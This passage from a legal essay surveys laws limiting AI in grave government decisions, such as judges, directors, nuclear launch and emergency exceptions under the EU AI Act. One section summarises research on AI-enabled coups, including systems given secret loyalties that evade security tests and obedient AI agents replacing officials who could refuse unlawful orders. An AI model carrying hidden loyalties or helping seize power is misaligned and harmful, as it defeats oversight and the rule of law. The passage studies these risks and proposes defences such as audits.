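The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22, but some states have rules for particular decisions. California bars health insurers from leaving it to AI to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another licensed professional must make that decision. Virginia passed a law in 2025 that reserves decisions on bail, prosecution, sentencing and parole for the responsible human, who may consider an AI tool's recommendation.

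The main federal constraint is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how agencies make rules and decisions. It requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the car safety regulator had acted arbitrarily when it scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without properly considering whether to require airbags alone. The Court explained that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and its choice. It may not rely on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignore an important aspect of the problem, or give an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

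When an agency makes a general rule, it usually has to publish a proposal, consider the public's comments and explain the final version. Courts also expect it to disclose the important studies and data it used. Courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers can't supply better ones later.

None of this forbids an agency from using AI. An official could ask a model to draft a rule on truck brakes, check the engineering evidence, correct the text and sign it. The agency runs a greater legal risk if it has a model summarise fifty thousand comments and the summary leaves out the one serious objection. A judge would probably treat that omission the same way as an overworked official's failure to read the file.

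*AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, an essay by legal research intern Arvind Salem in The Regulatory Review, argues that an agency can't know which factors a model used, and that the model's own account of its reasoning may be false. For example, if the model had picked up racial prejudice from social media posts in its training data, an agency that followed its recommendation would unknowingly rely on an improper factor. Commercial licences often keep the training data secret, which makes this harder to detect.

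Salem concedes that officials hide their reasons too. Courts rarely try to determine an official's real motives. They check whether the agency followed the right procedure and gave adequate reasons. Occasionally they conclude that a reason was contrived, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 when it rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. Salem argues that judges should be less forgiving with AI, because government can't avoid human imperfection but agencies can choose not to use a model. Officials also swear an oath, and laws protect them if they report wrongdoing.

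Salem's argument is strong when the model's output is itself the reason for a decision, as when an agency inspects a factory because a model gave it a score of 87. It is weaker when officials can test the recommendation against public evidence. His opening example fits an older, more ordinary kind of legal challenge, based on public notice. An Arkansas algorithm reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". A state judge eventually blocked the system because the agency had not given the public proper notice of the change, so the patients won without anyone having to explain how the algorithm worked internally.

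### Judges, directors and ministers

China has perhaps the most categorical rule on AI judges. A December 2022 opinion from the Supreme People's Court bars AI from replacing a judge's decision, however far the technology advances. Judges may use AI output only for reference, and they remain responsible for the judgment. People may decline a court's AI services or stop using them at any time. China has promoted AI in its courts more than most countries have, so the court was evidently not trying to keep the technology out.

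European limits are spread across national and EU law. Germany's constitution entrusts judicial power to "the judges", which German lawyers generally take to mean humans. French law forbids courts to base a judgment about someone's conduct on automated processing that evaluates that person's personality. The EU AI Act classifies systems that help courts interpret facts and law as high-risk. Its preamble adds that humans must make the final decisions, but a preamble guides interpretation and doesn't create a duty by itself.

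Company law excludes AI directors through its general rules on who can serve. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be "a natural person", meaning a human being. Germany has the same requirement for the management and supervisory boards of its public companies. Britain requires only one human director and lets other companies fill the remaining seats, but an AI system can't hold one of those seats because it isn't a legal person.

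These rules determine who can hold a board seat, but they do little to limit who or what does the analysis behind the board's decisions. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board. VITAL had no legal standing as a director, and the human members treated it as an observer, though they said they would not invest without its analysis. Directors who follow such advice remain liable for the result. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from employees and outside experts, but the statute was written with people in mind, and it is unsettled whether it covers reports from AI systems.

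Albania dealt with its AI minister, Diella, in a similar way. Diella has the title of minister, but the president's decree in September 2025 gave the prime minister, Edi Rama, legal responsibility for creating and running it.

The American laws against AI personhood differ in their drafting. Idaho's denies personhood to AI. Utah's bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, plants, the weather or bodies of water. North Dakota's excludes AI from the legal definition of a "person", which still includes organisations.

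Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argues that someone could set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that obliges it to follow a program's instructions, and then leave the company with no human members. The company would be the legal person, but the software would in effect control it. Other lawyers doubt that courts would tolerate this. A law that only denies personhood to AI doesn't clearly prevent it. Ohio's bill would also bar AI from managing companies, a provision aimed at roughly this problem.

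### The decision to use nuclear weapons

The US government has promised to keep a human in control of nuclear launch, mostly through policy rather than law. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The commitment therefore covers the information the president receives as well as the launch itself.

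In the defence act for 2025, Congress included a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires positive human action. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they signed no treaty and agreed on no way to verify compliance. A 2023 bill in Congress that did not pass would have gone further by barring federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control.

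All of these commitments allow AI a large role in early warning. A president with perhaps ten minutes to respond to an apparent missile attack might depend entirely on an AI system's assessment that the missiles were real. A human would make the decision, as the policy requires, but would have no practical way to check that assessment.

### Which limits are fixed

Any EU member state can write its own exceptions to Article 22 of the GDPR, so the article is not a fixed limit. The American duty to give reasons doesn't forbid any AI role. Article 14 of the AI Act regulates how a system works but doesn't require a person to make the decision.

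The fixed limits are China's rule on judges, the director requirements in Delaware and Germany, the state laws on personhood, the French rule on self-learning algorithms and the EU's rule against acting solely on a live facial recognition match. Germany's section 35a is fixed within its own limited field. (These are the ordinary rules. Emergency powers, and the AI Act's exclusion of military and national security systems, can still take a case outside some of them.)

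Nearly all of these rules allow AI to advise, and a government can satisfy most of them by having a person sign the decision. The French rule requires the most before the signature, because the authority must understand its own system, but even that rule applies only when the algorithm decides alone. No major legal system seems to have a general rule against AI *influencing* a grave decision, and it would be hard to write one without also barring judges from using search engines.

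Fixed limits also differ in how easy they are to repeal. Germany would need a two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament to change the constitutional provision on judges. The French parliament could amend its law on algorithms by an ordinary vote, but the Constitutional Council approved that law because of its safeguards and might strike down a version without them. Delaware's legislature can change its rule on directors at any time, and China's Supreme People's Court can withdraw its own opinion. The American commitment on nuclear launch is among the easiest to undo. A president can replace the posture review without Congress's approval, and the policy statement that Congress passed carries no penalty.

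## The case for fixed limits

Defenders of fixed limits want to reserve a few government roles for people, such as convicting someone of a crime or ordering troops to fire, even during a war or an epidemic. They rarely want to keep AI out of government altogether. They have several separate reasons, which support rather different rules.

### A person who can answer for the decision

People who use public power should have to answer for how they use it. Voters can question a minister, a court can punish an official who takes bribes, and a department can dismiss a caseworker who never reads the files.

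Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which has three parts: transparency (outsiders can see what an institution did and why), answerability (someone can make it justify itself) and sanction (it suffers consequences if it did badly). In a central bank, strength in one of these can make up for weakness in another. Few citizens can follow a decision on interest rates, but the governor has to defend it before the legislature, and politicians can eventually appoint somebody else. An AI system may be just as hard to follow, and it can't be punished by dismissal. Rost writes about a future system far more capable than any human institution, whose overseers could judge neither its explanations nor its results. But the lack of any sanction is already a problem with much simpler systems.

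One objection is that a person can be accountable for a system without making each decision. Albania's prime minister is legally responsible for its AI minister, and a government can switch off a bad system and sue the supplier. Involving a human also doesn't guarantee accountability. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that the EU's rule on automated decisions comes with no guidance on how to judge the quality of human review.

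*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), published on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, describes Nevada's plan for disputed unemployment claims. An AI tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would sign or revise. The state hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. If the referee disagreed with the tool, the department would investigate the discrepancy. Agreeing would trigger no such inquiry, so a busy referee would have a small but constant reason to agree.

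Defenders can reply that this objection supports a stricter rule, under which the law would require a person to decide each case, not only sign the ruling. A referee who heard the evidence and wrote the ruling can explain why she refused a man's claim, which a prime minister can't do when a system refused it. She also takes more care because she knows someone may ask.

Accountability requires a named person with enough time to think. That doesn't obviously require a ban on AI deciding cases, since a legislature could set a minimum time per case instead. But time is the first thing officials lose in an emergency, and a minimum time is much easier to relax quietly than a rule about who may decide.

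### Whether anyone has a right to a human decision

Other defenders argue that the person affected by a decision has a right to have a human make it. Aziz Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, retells a story that makes this idea attractive in *A Right to a Human Decision*. An automated background check mistakenly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, and she was unable to get federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

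Huq nevertheless rejects the right. He first asks what it could mean, since every machine decision already involves the people who choose the system's data and goal. The right adds something only if it requires a person to judge the case after the machine has classified someone. He then considers four possible justifications for it.

One is **accuracy**. Where people and machine-learning tools can do the same task, Huq argues, the tools often make fewer mistakes, and a human reviewer may add new errors while correcting old ones. His example is the federal sentencing guidelines, which worked like a very simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from them, and differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places. (Inconsistency isn't quite the same as error, since some judges may have been responding to real differences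 between cases.)

Another argument for fixed limits is the person's interest in being heard. Huq doubts that a human hearing is always more dignified. A rushed official may dislike the applicant or discuss her failings in front of strangers, while an automated system doesn't show contempt. Officials' reasoning can also be as opaque as software. He takes Taylor's case more seriously, because she had information that the system lacked, but he objects to requiring human review for everyone because of it, since the extra procedure harms the people it is supposed to protect if reviewers make more mistakes than they correct.

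People also complain that a machine judges them by statistics about others. Huq replies that governments already rely on such statistics when they require seat belts or vaccinations, and he sees no obvious objection to using them for predictions. Using them to blame someone for a past act is different. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses from this that the screen is blue, and a friend walking past sees that it is. Both are right, but only the friend's belief depends on what the screen was showing. Punishing people on evidence like the owner's guess won't deter anyone, because the evidence would point to them whether or not they had committed the act. Huq accepts this, but considers deterrence an interest of the state, not a right of the accused.

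The last justification concerns **power**, because machine learning favours organisations with a lot of data and computers, above all the state. Huq sympathises with this worry but thinks an individual right is a poor remedy, because it relies on scattered, vulnerable people to correct the imbalance one lawsuit at a time.

He would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that meets standards of due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes up his conclusion and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade. Some European scholars are also losing confidence in the right. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, examines its purposes, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to protect human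 agency by other means.

Defenders have two decent replies. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that people who justify machines by pointing to human failings overlook the special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about humans. Huq partly agrees, and would keep machines away from decisions with an ethical component, which covers much of what courts do. But he treats this as a technical limit, and he was writing in 2020 about narrow prediction tools. Today's models can discuss moral questions fluently, so anyone who wants the limit to stay fixed needs a reason that will still hold as models improve.

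The other reply is that Taylor needed a way to challenge the result. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to do that, modelled on due process. Such a right would have helped her directly, but it would not bar AI from any role.

Huq's critique seriously weakens the case for a general individual right, but it is a weaker objection to fixed limits that have a different purpose. His point about power is that individuals are badly placed to restrain a state by claiming their rights, and a flat ban on an AI role doesn't depend on their doing so.

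### Officials who can refuse

A ruler needs other people to carry out orders, and those people sometimes refuse. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), explains how AI could remove this check on an American president.

Federal employees have reasons to resist an unlawful order. The law protects them from dismissal if they refuse, a later president's prosecutors may charge them if they comply, and they have moral and political commitments of their own. AI agents have none of these reasons by default, and their developers will probably optimise them for obedience. In one imagined scenario, a president commands a swarm of "loyal robotic bureaucrats" in place of a fragmented civil service. Rozenshtein has separately argued that AI will expand presidential power.

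Employees also leak. The public learned of the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. Agencies will build AI systems that keep secrets, so officials may prefer to use them for their most controversial work. Even when nobody leaks or refuses, people work slowly enough to give a court time to stop an unlawful programme. A government using AI agents might complete the programme before a court could act.

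*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators currently depend on soldiers, civil servants and a wider workforce, which spreads power. If AI systems could replace all of these people, a head of state could make the systems personally loyal and stage a coup without recruiting supporters. The report describes two other routes. Someone at an AI company could give a system a secret loyalty that security tests miss and that takes effect after the military deploys it, or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks.

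O'Keefe and colleagues expect fast-moving threats from AI to make presidents rely more on emergency powers. A leader planning to seize power has a motive to declare an emergency even without such a threat. If the law lets AI replace soldiers or police officers in an emergency, that leader can use the exception as easily as an honest leader could.

One objection is that people are an unreliable check. American soldiers killed hundreds of civilians at My Lai in 1968, and the public didn't hear about it for more than a year. Officials can also obstruct an elected government's lawful policies. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that reasonable people disagree about how much bureaucratic friction is desirable, and none of them thinks AI should be kept out of administration entirely.

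Another objection is that AI systems could be better than officials at refusing unlawful orders. The research agenda includes the question of whether developers could build government systems that automatically obey court orders or report abuses to Congress. Unlike an official, such a system would have no pension to lose. If it worked, replacing officials with it might strengthen the rule of law.

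But someone has to specify what counts as unlawful and check that the system complies, and the executive branch would buy and run the systems meant to restrain it. A president who wants thousands of human officials to break the law has to persuade or frighten many of them, whereas a change to one model can affect every copy at once. Secret loyalties make checking even harder, so *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends audits for them, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

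These are mostly rules about how to build, buy and share AI, so the people who make this argument best are not asking for a general ban on AI roles. The argument supports a narrower fixed limit on replacing the people whose refusal could stop a coup, such as soldiers, police officers and perhaps prosecutors. It gives little reason to object to software that reads tax returns. Huq, though sceptical, concedes something similar about armed drones. He thinks one could plausibly speak of an obligation to keep a person involved if doing so led a government to use lethal force less often without seriously harming its war effort.

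### Binding a future government

Defenders of fixed limits also argue that a rule with an emergency exception fails exactly when people need it. This is a version of an old argument about constitutions that the political theorist Jon Elster has done more than most to develop, though he later did as much to undermine it.

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. Elster calls this precommitment. A person who expects to choose badly later removes the bad option now, or makes it slower or harder to take. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he suggested that some democratic institutions, such as independent central banks, could work the same way for a whole society.

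Elster's *Ulises revisitado* lists delays, large majorities and the separation of powers as ways a society can keep itself from acting on impulse. Norway requires one parliament to propose a constitutional amendment and another to adopt it, which gives sudden passions time to cool. Many constitutions apply the idea most directly by forbidding amendments during a state of emergency.

Precommitment can be useful even when passion isn't a danger. Suppose a government announces that it won't inflate the currency. If unions then accept modest pay rises, the government could create jobs by inflating after all. The unions know this, so they demand higher pay from the start, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Everyone would be better off if the government couldn't inflate, which is the standard case for handing monetary policy to an independent central bank.

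Limits on AI could fail in a similar way. If a health ministry expects to get permission for AI triage in the next epidemic, it may buy the system in advance and stop training triage staff. When the epidemic arrives, the ministry really does need the exception, partly because it expected to get one. A credible fixed limit would have given it a reason to keep training staff.

Elster later changed his mind about much of this. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he credits his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, with the remark that political actors only ever want to bind other people. Elster thinks this goes too far, but finds it more accurate than the idea that constitutions are essentially self-restraint. In July 1789 Louis XVI had massed troops around Versailles, where the French constituent assembly was meeting, so the constitution of 1791 barred the king from moving troops within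 about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The king had no part in that decision. Similarly, if 51% of an assembly fear that they will soon be outvoted on property rights, they can bind their opponents and successors by requiring a 67% majority for any change.

Societies do sometimes bind themselves. Elster's example is the Hungarian assembly that in 1989–90 created a constitutional court with the power to strike down parliament's own laws. But he also argues that a society usually has nothing outside itself to enforce such limits. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, similarly asks what could bind a political community as the ropes bound Ulysses. Poland once had a statute requiring a two-thirds vote in parliament to overturn a decision of its constitutional court, but a simple majority could repeal the statute, so it gave the court's decisions almost no protection.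 Most of the fixed limits on AI in ordinary legislation have the same weakness.

The doubt about binding others is quite serious when applied to AI. A parliament that in 2027 bars AI from allocating medicine mostly restricts later governments, which may know much more about both AI and the disease. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They can easily tell in the story because everyone knows that the song kills, but in an epidemic the government in the middle of the crisis may be wiser than the one that set the limit. George Mason made this point at the Philadelphia convention of 1787. He hated paper money but refused to ban it, because he couldn't foresee every emergency and thought the revolutionary war could not have been fought under such a ban.

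Elster offers a partial reply by separating why people adopted a constraint from whether it has good effects. The French rule about troops was a sensible precaution, even though the assembly was binding someone else. Fixed limits on AI can likewise be justified as a check on future rulers, but their defenders can't then describe them as a society wisely restraining itself. They have to show that, for the role in question, future governments are more likely to abuse an exception than to need it. This is plausible for AI soldiers but much less so for AI triage.

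*Ulysses Unbound* also quotes Spinoza, who offers a kind of answer to the question about ropes. He wrote that a king's ministers obey him when they refuse a command that breaks the fundamental laws, just as Ulysses's crew obeyed him by leaving him tied up. On this account, the ropes are largely the officials who can refuse such commands, so a limit on replacing them with obedient AI systems would help protect the other limits too.

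### Taking the job back

Suppose the health ministry gives AI triage a two-year trial. The committees that used to rank patients stop meeting, experienced staff retire or move to other work, and the ministry trains no replacements. New software orders and delivers drugs according to the AI's ranking. When the two years are up, parliament will probably renew the system's legal authority, because it can end that authority overnight but can't find forty experienced triage doctors as quickly.

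A sunset clause therefore protects less than it seems to, because it ends the permission to use the system without restoring the ability to manage without it. Rost similarly argues that having the technical means to shut down a powerful AI system is not enough. Identifiable human institutions also need the authority to do so and the abilities required to exercise that authority. The same is true of less powerful systems. The ministry's right to overrule a ranking is of little use if the only people who can tell whether the ranking is sound have left.

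Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, warns that turning legal rules into algorithms makes them harder to change, which is a particular problem for judge-made law because it develops case by case. Huq also sees some value in leaving a law's aims partly open so that people can update them.

Flint, Michigan, is a counterexample. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city dropped a very effective machine-learning tool for predicting which homes had dangerous water pipes and went back to human judgement. The tool had only chosen where to dig, so the city still had its crews and officials who could draw up a list of addresses. This suggests that how easily a government can withdraw an AI system depends on how much of the surrounding work AI has taken over, not on whether the system has a role at all.

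A government could also preserve its options by paying for a reserve of trained staff, who would stay in practice by handling a share of cases by hand. But the reserve would look like waste in every year without a failure, making it an obvious target for a finance ministry looking for savings. The US Agriculture Department is already struggling to keep people involved because of staff cuts. Irreversibility is still plausible rather than well documented as a mechanism, and it is a stronger argument against letting AI take over a whole service than against letting it make a single decision, which is what fixed limits usually prohibit.

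### What a fixed limit costs

Returning to human judgment also caused harm in Flint. According to Huq, people choosing where to dig found defective pipes at a far lower rate than the tool had. Crews dug up sound pipes while other households waited, which harmed the same residents whose distrust had led the city to abandon the tool.

Fixed limits could do more harm in criminal justice. Huq cites a 2016 study of domestic violence cases in which Berk, Sorenson and Barnes estimated that using machine forecasts to decide whom to release before trial could cut repeat offending among those released from 20% to 10%. Critics dispute that anyone can predict individual violence well, and the estimate is based on past cases rather than a test in a working court. But if it is even roughly right, reserving the decision for unaided judges means that some people are hurt who otherwise would not be.

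The trade-off is starker with the scarce antiviral. Suppose there are 10,000 courses of the drug, and that doctors choosing alone would save 2,000 lives with them, while following an AI ranking would save 2,200. A law that kept AI out of the choice entirely would lead to 200 more deaths. A law that let doctors see the ranking but required them to decide would lead to fewer extra deaths, perhaps none, as long as there were enough doctors. In the worst weeks of the epidemic there wouldn't be enough, and patients would die waiting for a doctor to decide.

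Defenders of the limit can't avoid this problem by saying that the system might be wrong, because the hard case is the one where it's right. Their answer has to be that keeping the limit prevents more harm elsewhere by preventing abuses. Nobody can count abuses that never happened, while the 200 patients have names and families who will be on television. This is partly why defenders don't want to leave the choice to a government during a crisis, and also why keeping the limit looks so cruel to everyone else.

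How much harm a fixed limit does depends heavily on the role. Denying AI legal personhood does almost no harm in an epidemic, because the ministry can still use the system. Requiring a human to order a nuclear launch might add a few minutes' delay, which most people would gladly accept. A ban on AI deciding who gets treatment could lead to hundreds of deaths in a single month, and the arguments about coups and obedient soldiers barely support it.

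## The case for limits with emergency exceptions written in advance

A health minister who could save 200 more patients by breaking a ban on AI triage might well break it, and most voters would probably approve. For this reason, some people want emergency exceptions written in advance. They agree with defenders of fixed limits that some AI roles need legal limits, but they expect a government in a crisis to break a rule that leaves it no lawful way to act. They therefore want rules that let it act under certain conditions, which they expect it to obey.

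James Madison made a similar argument in 1788 in the *Federalist Papers*, essays defending the proposed American constitution. He thought constitutional barriers wouldn't stop a country from trying to save itself, and would do harm because each necessary breach would set a precedent for unnecessary ones. If a minister breaks the ban on AI triage for good reasons, that makes it easier for a later minister to break another ban for bad ones. A written exception lets the first minister act without breaking the rule.

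The best-known modern version of this argument is *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), which the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman wrote after the attacks of September 11. Ackerman fears a cycle in which each successful attack leads to harsher laws that fail to prevent the next one. He respects people who insist on every right at all times, but thinks they will lose. A government that let legal rules stop it from preventing a second attack would lose public support, so politicians would ignore the rules and the public would applaud them. He would therefore allow strong measures for a short time and focus on making sure they end, while forbidding some extreme measures throughout.

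Ackerman argues from how politicians behave under pressure and doesn't compare countries that had written exceptions with countries that had none. His prediction is also more convincing for some AI roles than for others. He assumes the government would rather obey the law and needs a lawful way to cope, which fairly describes a health ministry in an epidemic but not a leader planning a coup. Someone could consistently support a written emergency exception for AI triage and a limit without exceptions for AI soldiers.

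### What a derogation has to satisfy

Human rights treaties contain the most widely accepted written exceptions. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights set much the same conditions for a derogation, starting with an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. In *Lawless v Ireland* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights took this to mean a crisis that affects the whole population and endangers the organised life of the community. That could include a severe epidemic but not a backlog of benefit claims.

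The state may go only as far as the situation strictly requires. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, applies this test to how long a measure lasts, where it applies and what it covers. A government that suspended a right to a human decision would therefore have to justify doing so for these patients, in these places and for this long. If hospitals in the north still had enough doctors to decide each case, the government could hardly claim it needed to suspend the right there.

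The measures must also be consistent with the state's other obligations under international law. Article 15 lacks the Covenant's ban on discriminatory measures, but every state bound by the European Convention has also joined the Covenant, so the ban still applies.

The two treaties differ slightly on formalities. Article 15 doesn't mention the official proclamation that the Covenant requires, but it requires the state to keep the Secretary General of the Council of Europe informed of its measures and the reasons for them, and to report when they have ended.

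Neither treaty lists a human decision among the protections that states may not suspend in an emergency. The Covenant's list includes basic protections such as the right to life, as well as freedom from prison for failing to honour a contract, protection from retroactive criminal law, and freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The European list is shorter, though later protocols have added to it, for instance by banning the death penalty.

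The UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the Covenant comes closest to making a human decision non-derogable. The committee wrote in 2001 that even in an emergency, only a court of law may convict someone of a crime, and a detained person must still be able to ask a court whether the detention is lawful. It didn't specify that a court consists of humans, presumably because nobody had suggested anything else, but a government that let software convict people would have great difficulty persuading the committee that the software was a court.

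In its 2018 comment on the right to life, the committee also warned that autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement raise difficult legal and ethical questions. It said states should not use them unless it is established that their use respects the right to life. This condition is a serious obstacle to using such weapons, but it doesn't require a person to decide on each shot.

For the scarce antiviral, the treaties would let a government suspend whatever right to a human decision they contain, if the situation strictly required it. That would not suspend the GDPR or the EU AI Act, which are separate laws with their own exceptions. The treaties also set no time limit on emergencies, so a government can keep renewing a derogation as long as it can argue that the threat continues. Ackerman tried to solve this problem.

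### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman would let the executive act alone only until the legislature could meet. The legislature would then have to vote repeatedly to keep the emergency going, and each vote would need a larger majority than the last, up to 80%. He calls this the "supermajoritarian escalator". In a chamber of 200 members, all of them voting, the highest threshold would be 160 votes.

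| Stage | How long it lasts | Votes needed | Members who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive acts alone | One week, or two at most if the legislature isn't sitting | None | None |
| First vote | Two or three months | 101 (a simple majority) | 100 |
| Second vote | Two months | 120 (60%) | 81 |
| Third vote | Two months | 140 (70%) | 61 |
| Every later vote | Two months each | 160 (80%) | 41 |

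Suppose the governing coalition has 125 seats and the opposition has 75. The coalition can win the first two votes alone. If the first period is the shorter one, the coalition needs 15 opposition votes a little over four months into the emergency. It needs 35 two months later, and again every two months after that.

Ackerman expects the later votes to influence the government from the beginning. A president who knows that the opposition will soon have a veto has a reason to use the powers cautiously. The rising threshold also makes it harder for the ruling party to campaign as the country's saviour, because the emergency depends on opposition votes. Legislators who are afraid of looking weak benefit too, because they can vote for the emergency straight after the attack, when a simple majority would have passed it anyway, and later vote against it, explaining that they have already supported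 it twice.

Ackerman took some inspiration from the Roman Republic, where a consul could appoint a dictator in a crisis but could not appoint himself, and the dictator had to leave office within six months. About ninety men held the post over three centuries, and according to Ackerman none of them broke the time limit. He doubts that a modern country would want to replace an experienced prime minister during a crisis, so his scheme leaves the executive in place and makes its powers harder to renew. It would also fully compensate innocent people whom the government detained.

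A time limit achieves little if the same majority that wanted the emergency can extend it. Israel's system shows this problem, which the escalator is meant to prevent. An Israeli emergency lasts at most a year, but parliament can renew it by a simple majority as often as it likes. When Ackerman was writing, the country had been in an official state of emergency since its founding in 1948.

The scheme suits terrorism better than epidemics. Ackerman thinks emergency powers after an attack exist to reassure a frightened public and prevent a second attack, and the need for reassurance usually fades within months. An epidemic may be at its worst in the seventh month, when 41 members could switch off an AI system that was saving lives, perhaps to extract a concession on something unrelated. A legislature could reduce this risk by voting on the AI exception separately. A minority could then return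 the decisions to doctors without cutting off emergency money for hospitals.

The escalator also can't restrain a party that has 165 of the 200 seats. In the United States, it would probably have to be an ordinary statute, since Ackerman considers a constitutional amendment hopeless. Congress could repeal it by a simple majority, although doing so during an emergency would be conspicuous.

*The anti-emergency Constitution*, a reply by Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge, opposes the whole approach. It objects to planned gaps in the constitution during which people in power do whatever they think will save the nation. This objection applies more strongly to a general state of emergency than to a narrow exception to one rule. A statute that let a ministry use AI triage for two months would leave the courts open and the rest of the law in force.

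### How Article 46 of the EU AI Act works

Article 46 of the EU AI Act is a narrow exception of this kind. It lets a country's market surveillance authority, which regulates AI products there, approve a high-risk system before its conformity assessment is finished.

The authority can do this only on a justified request and for exceptional reasons concerning public security, people's life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The approval is temporary and applies only in that country. The assessment must be completed without undue delay.

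The authority may approve the system only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight. Article 46 therefore postpones the formal assessment but doesn't relax the standards. Even at the height of an epidemic, the authority could not use Article 46 to approve a system that no one could effectively oversee.

The authority then tells the European Commission and the other member states, though it need not share sensitive details of police operations. If nobody objects within 15 calendar days, the approval counts as justified. If another member state objects, or the Commission thinks the approval breaks EU law, the Commission consults the country concerned, hears from the companies or agencies involved, and decides. If it finds the approval unjustified, the national authority must withdraw it. The article doesn't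 require anyone to stop using the system in the meantime, and it sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

Police and civil protection authorities can start using a specific system without first getting approval if exceptional reasons of public security make it urgent, or if there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must request approval during or after the use, without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system has produced.

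On this route, nobody outside the agency has to check the system before it affects people. The duty to discard results can't undo what officers have already done with them. By the time the results are deleted, a wrongly identified man may have spent a night in a cell, or a rescue service may have sent its boats to the wrong side of a flooded town.

Article 46 may also save less time than it seems to. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the developer carries out the conformity assessment itself, and only some biometric systems need an outside assessor. If a ministry asked for early approval of a benefits system, a regulator would have to judge whether the system met requirements that the developer could otherwise have checked itself, and that might well take longer. The exception is more useful for those biometric systems, because the wait for an assessor could be long.

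The European Union's July 2026 amendments postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 46 is in Section 5, as Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49) — High-risk AI systems* sets out. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that provisions without a date of their own still start in August 2026. On this reading, Article 46 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it has almost nothing to make an exception to, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk, set the requirements and oblige developers to have their systems assessed don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a government can use most such systems without asking for an exception.

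### Other ways out of European rules

The AI Act's exception for live facial recognition is stricter than Article 46, mainly because a court or an independent authority must approve the use. Police may identify people in public places in real time only to find missing people or victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in serious crimes. National law must also permit it. In urgent cases, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If they don't get it, they must stop and delete all the data and results.

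The 24-hour limit makes this exception much easier to enforce. An agency can argue for weeks about whether it requested authorization "without undue delay", as Article 46 requires, but anyone with the records can check whether it did so within 24 hours. The exception also doesn't require the government to declare that an emergency has begun or ended. One missing child can be enough, so police may use it on ordinary days.

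Article 2(3) of the Act is far broader. It excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. The exemption has no time limit, and the Act doesn't require the government to get approval or tell anyone.

The exclusion's main restriction is the word "exclusively". According to the Act's preamble, a system built for the army comes under the Act if someone uses it for policing or humanitarian work, even temporarily. A government that called an epidemic a threat to national security would still struggle to exclude a hospital's triage software, because the hospital would be using it to treat patients. A country under armed attack could make a much better case for excluding software that searches for saboteurs. Governments have an incentive to describe borderline systems as national security systems, since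 they then avoid both the ordinary rules and the conditions attached to the exceptions.

Article 23 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also allows EU or national legislation to restrict many of the regulation's rights, including the protection from automated decisions in Article 22. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate for a listed purpose, such as national security or public health, and it must respect the essence of people's fundamental rights. The legislation must also specify, where relevant, which data it covers, how far it restricts the rights and what safeguards prevent abuse.

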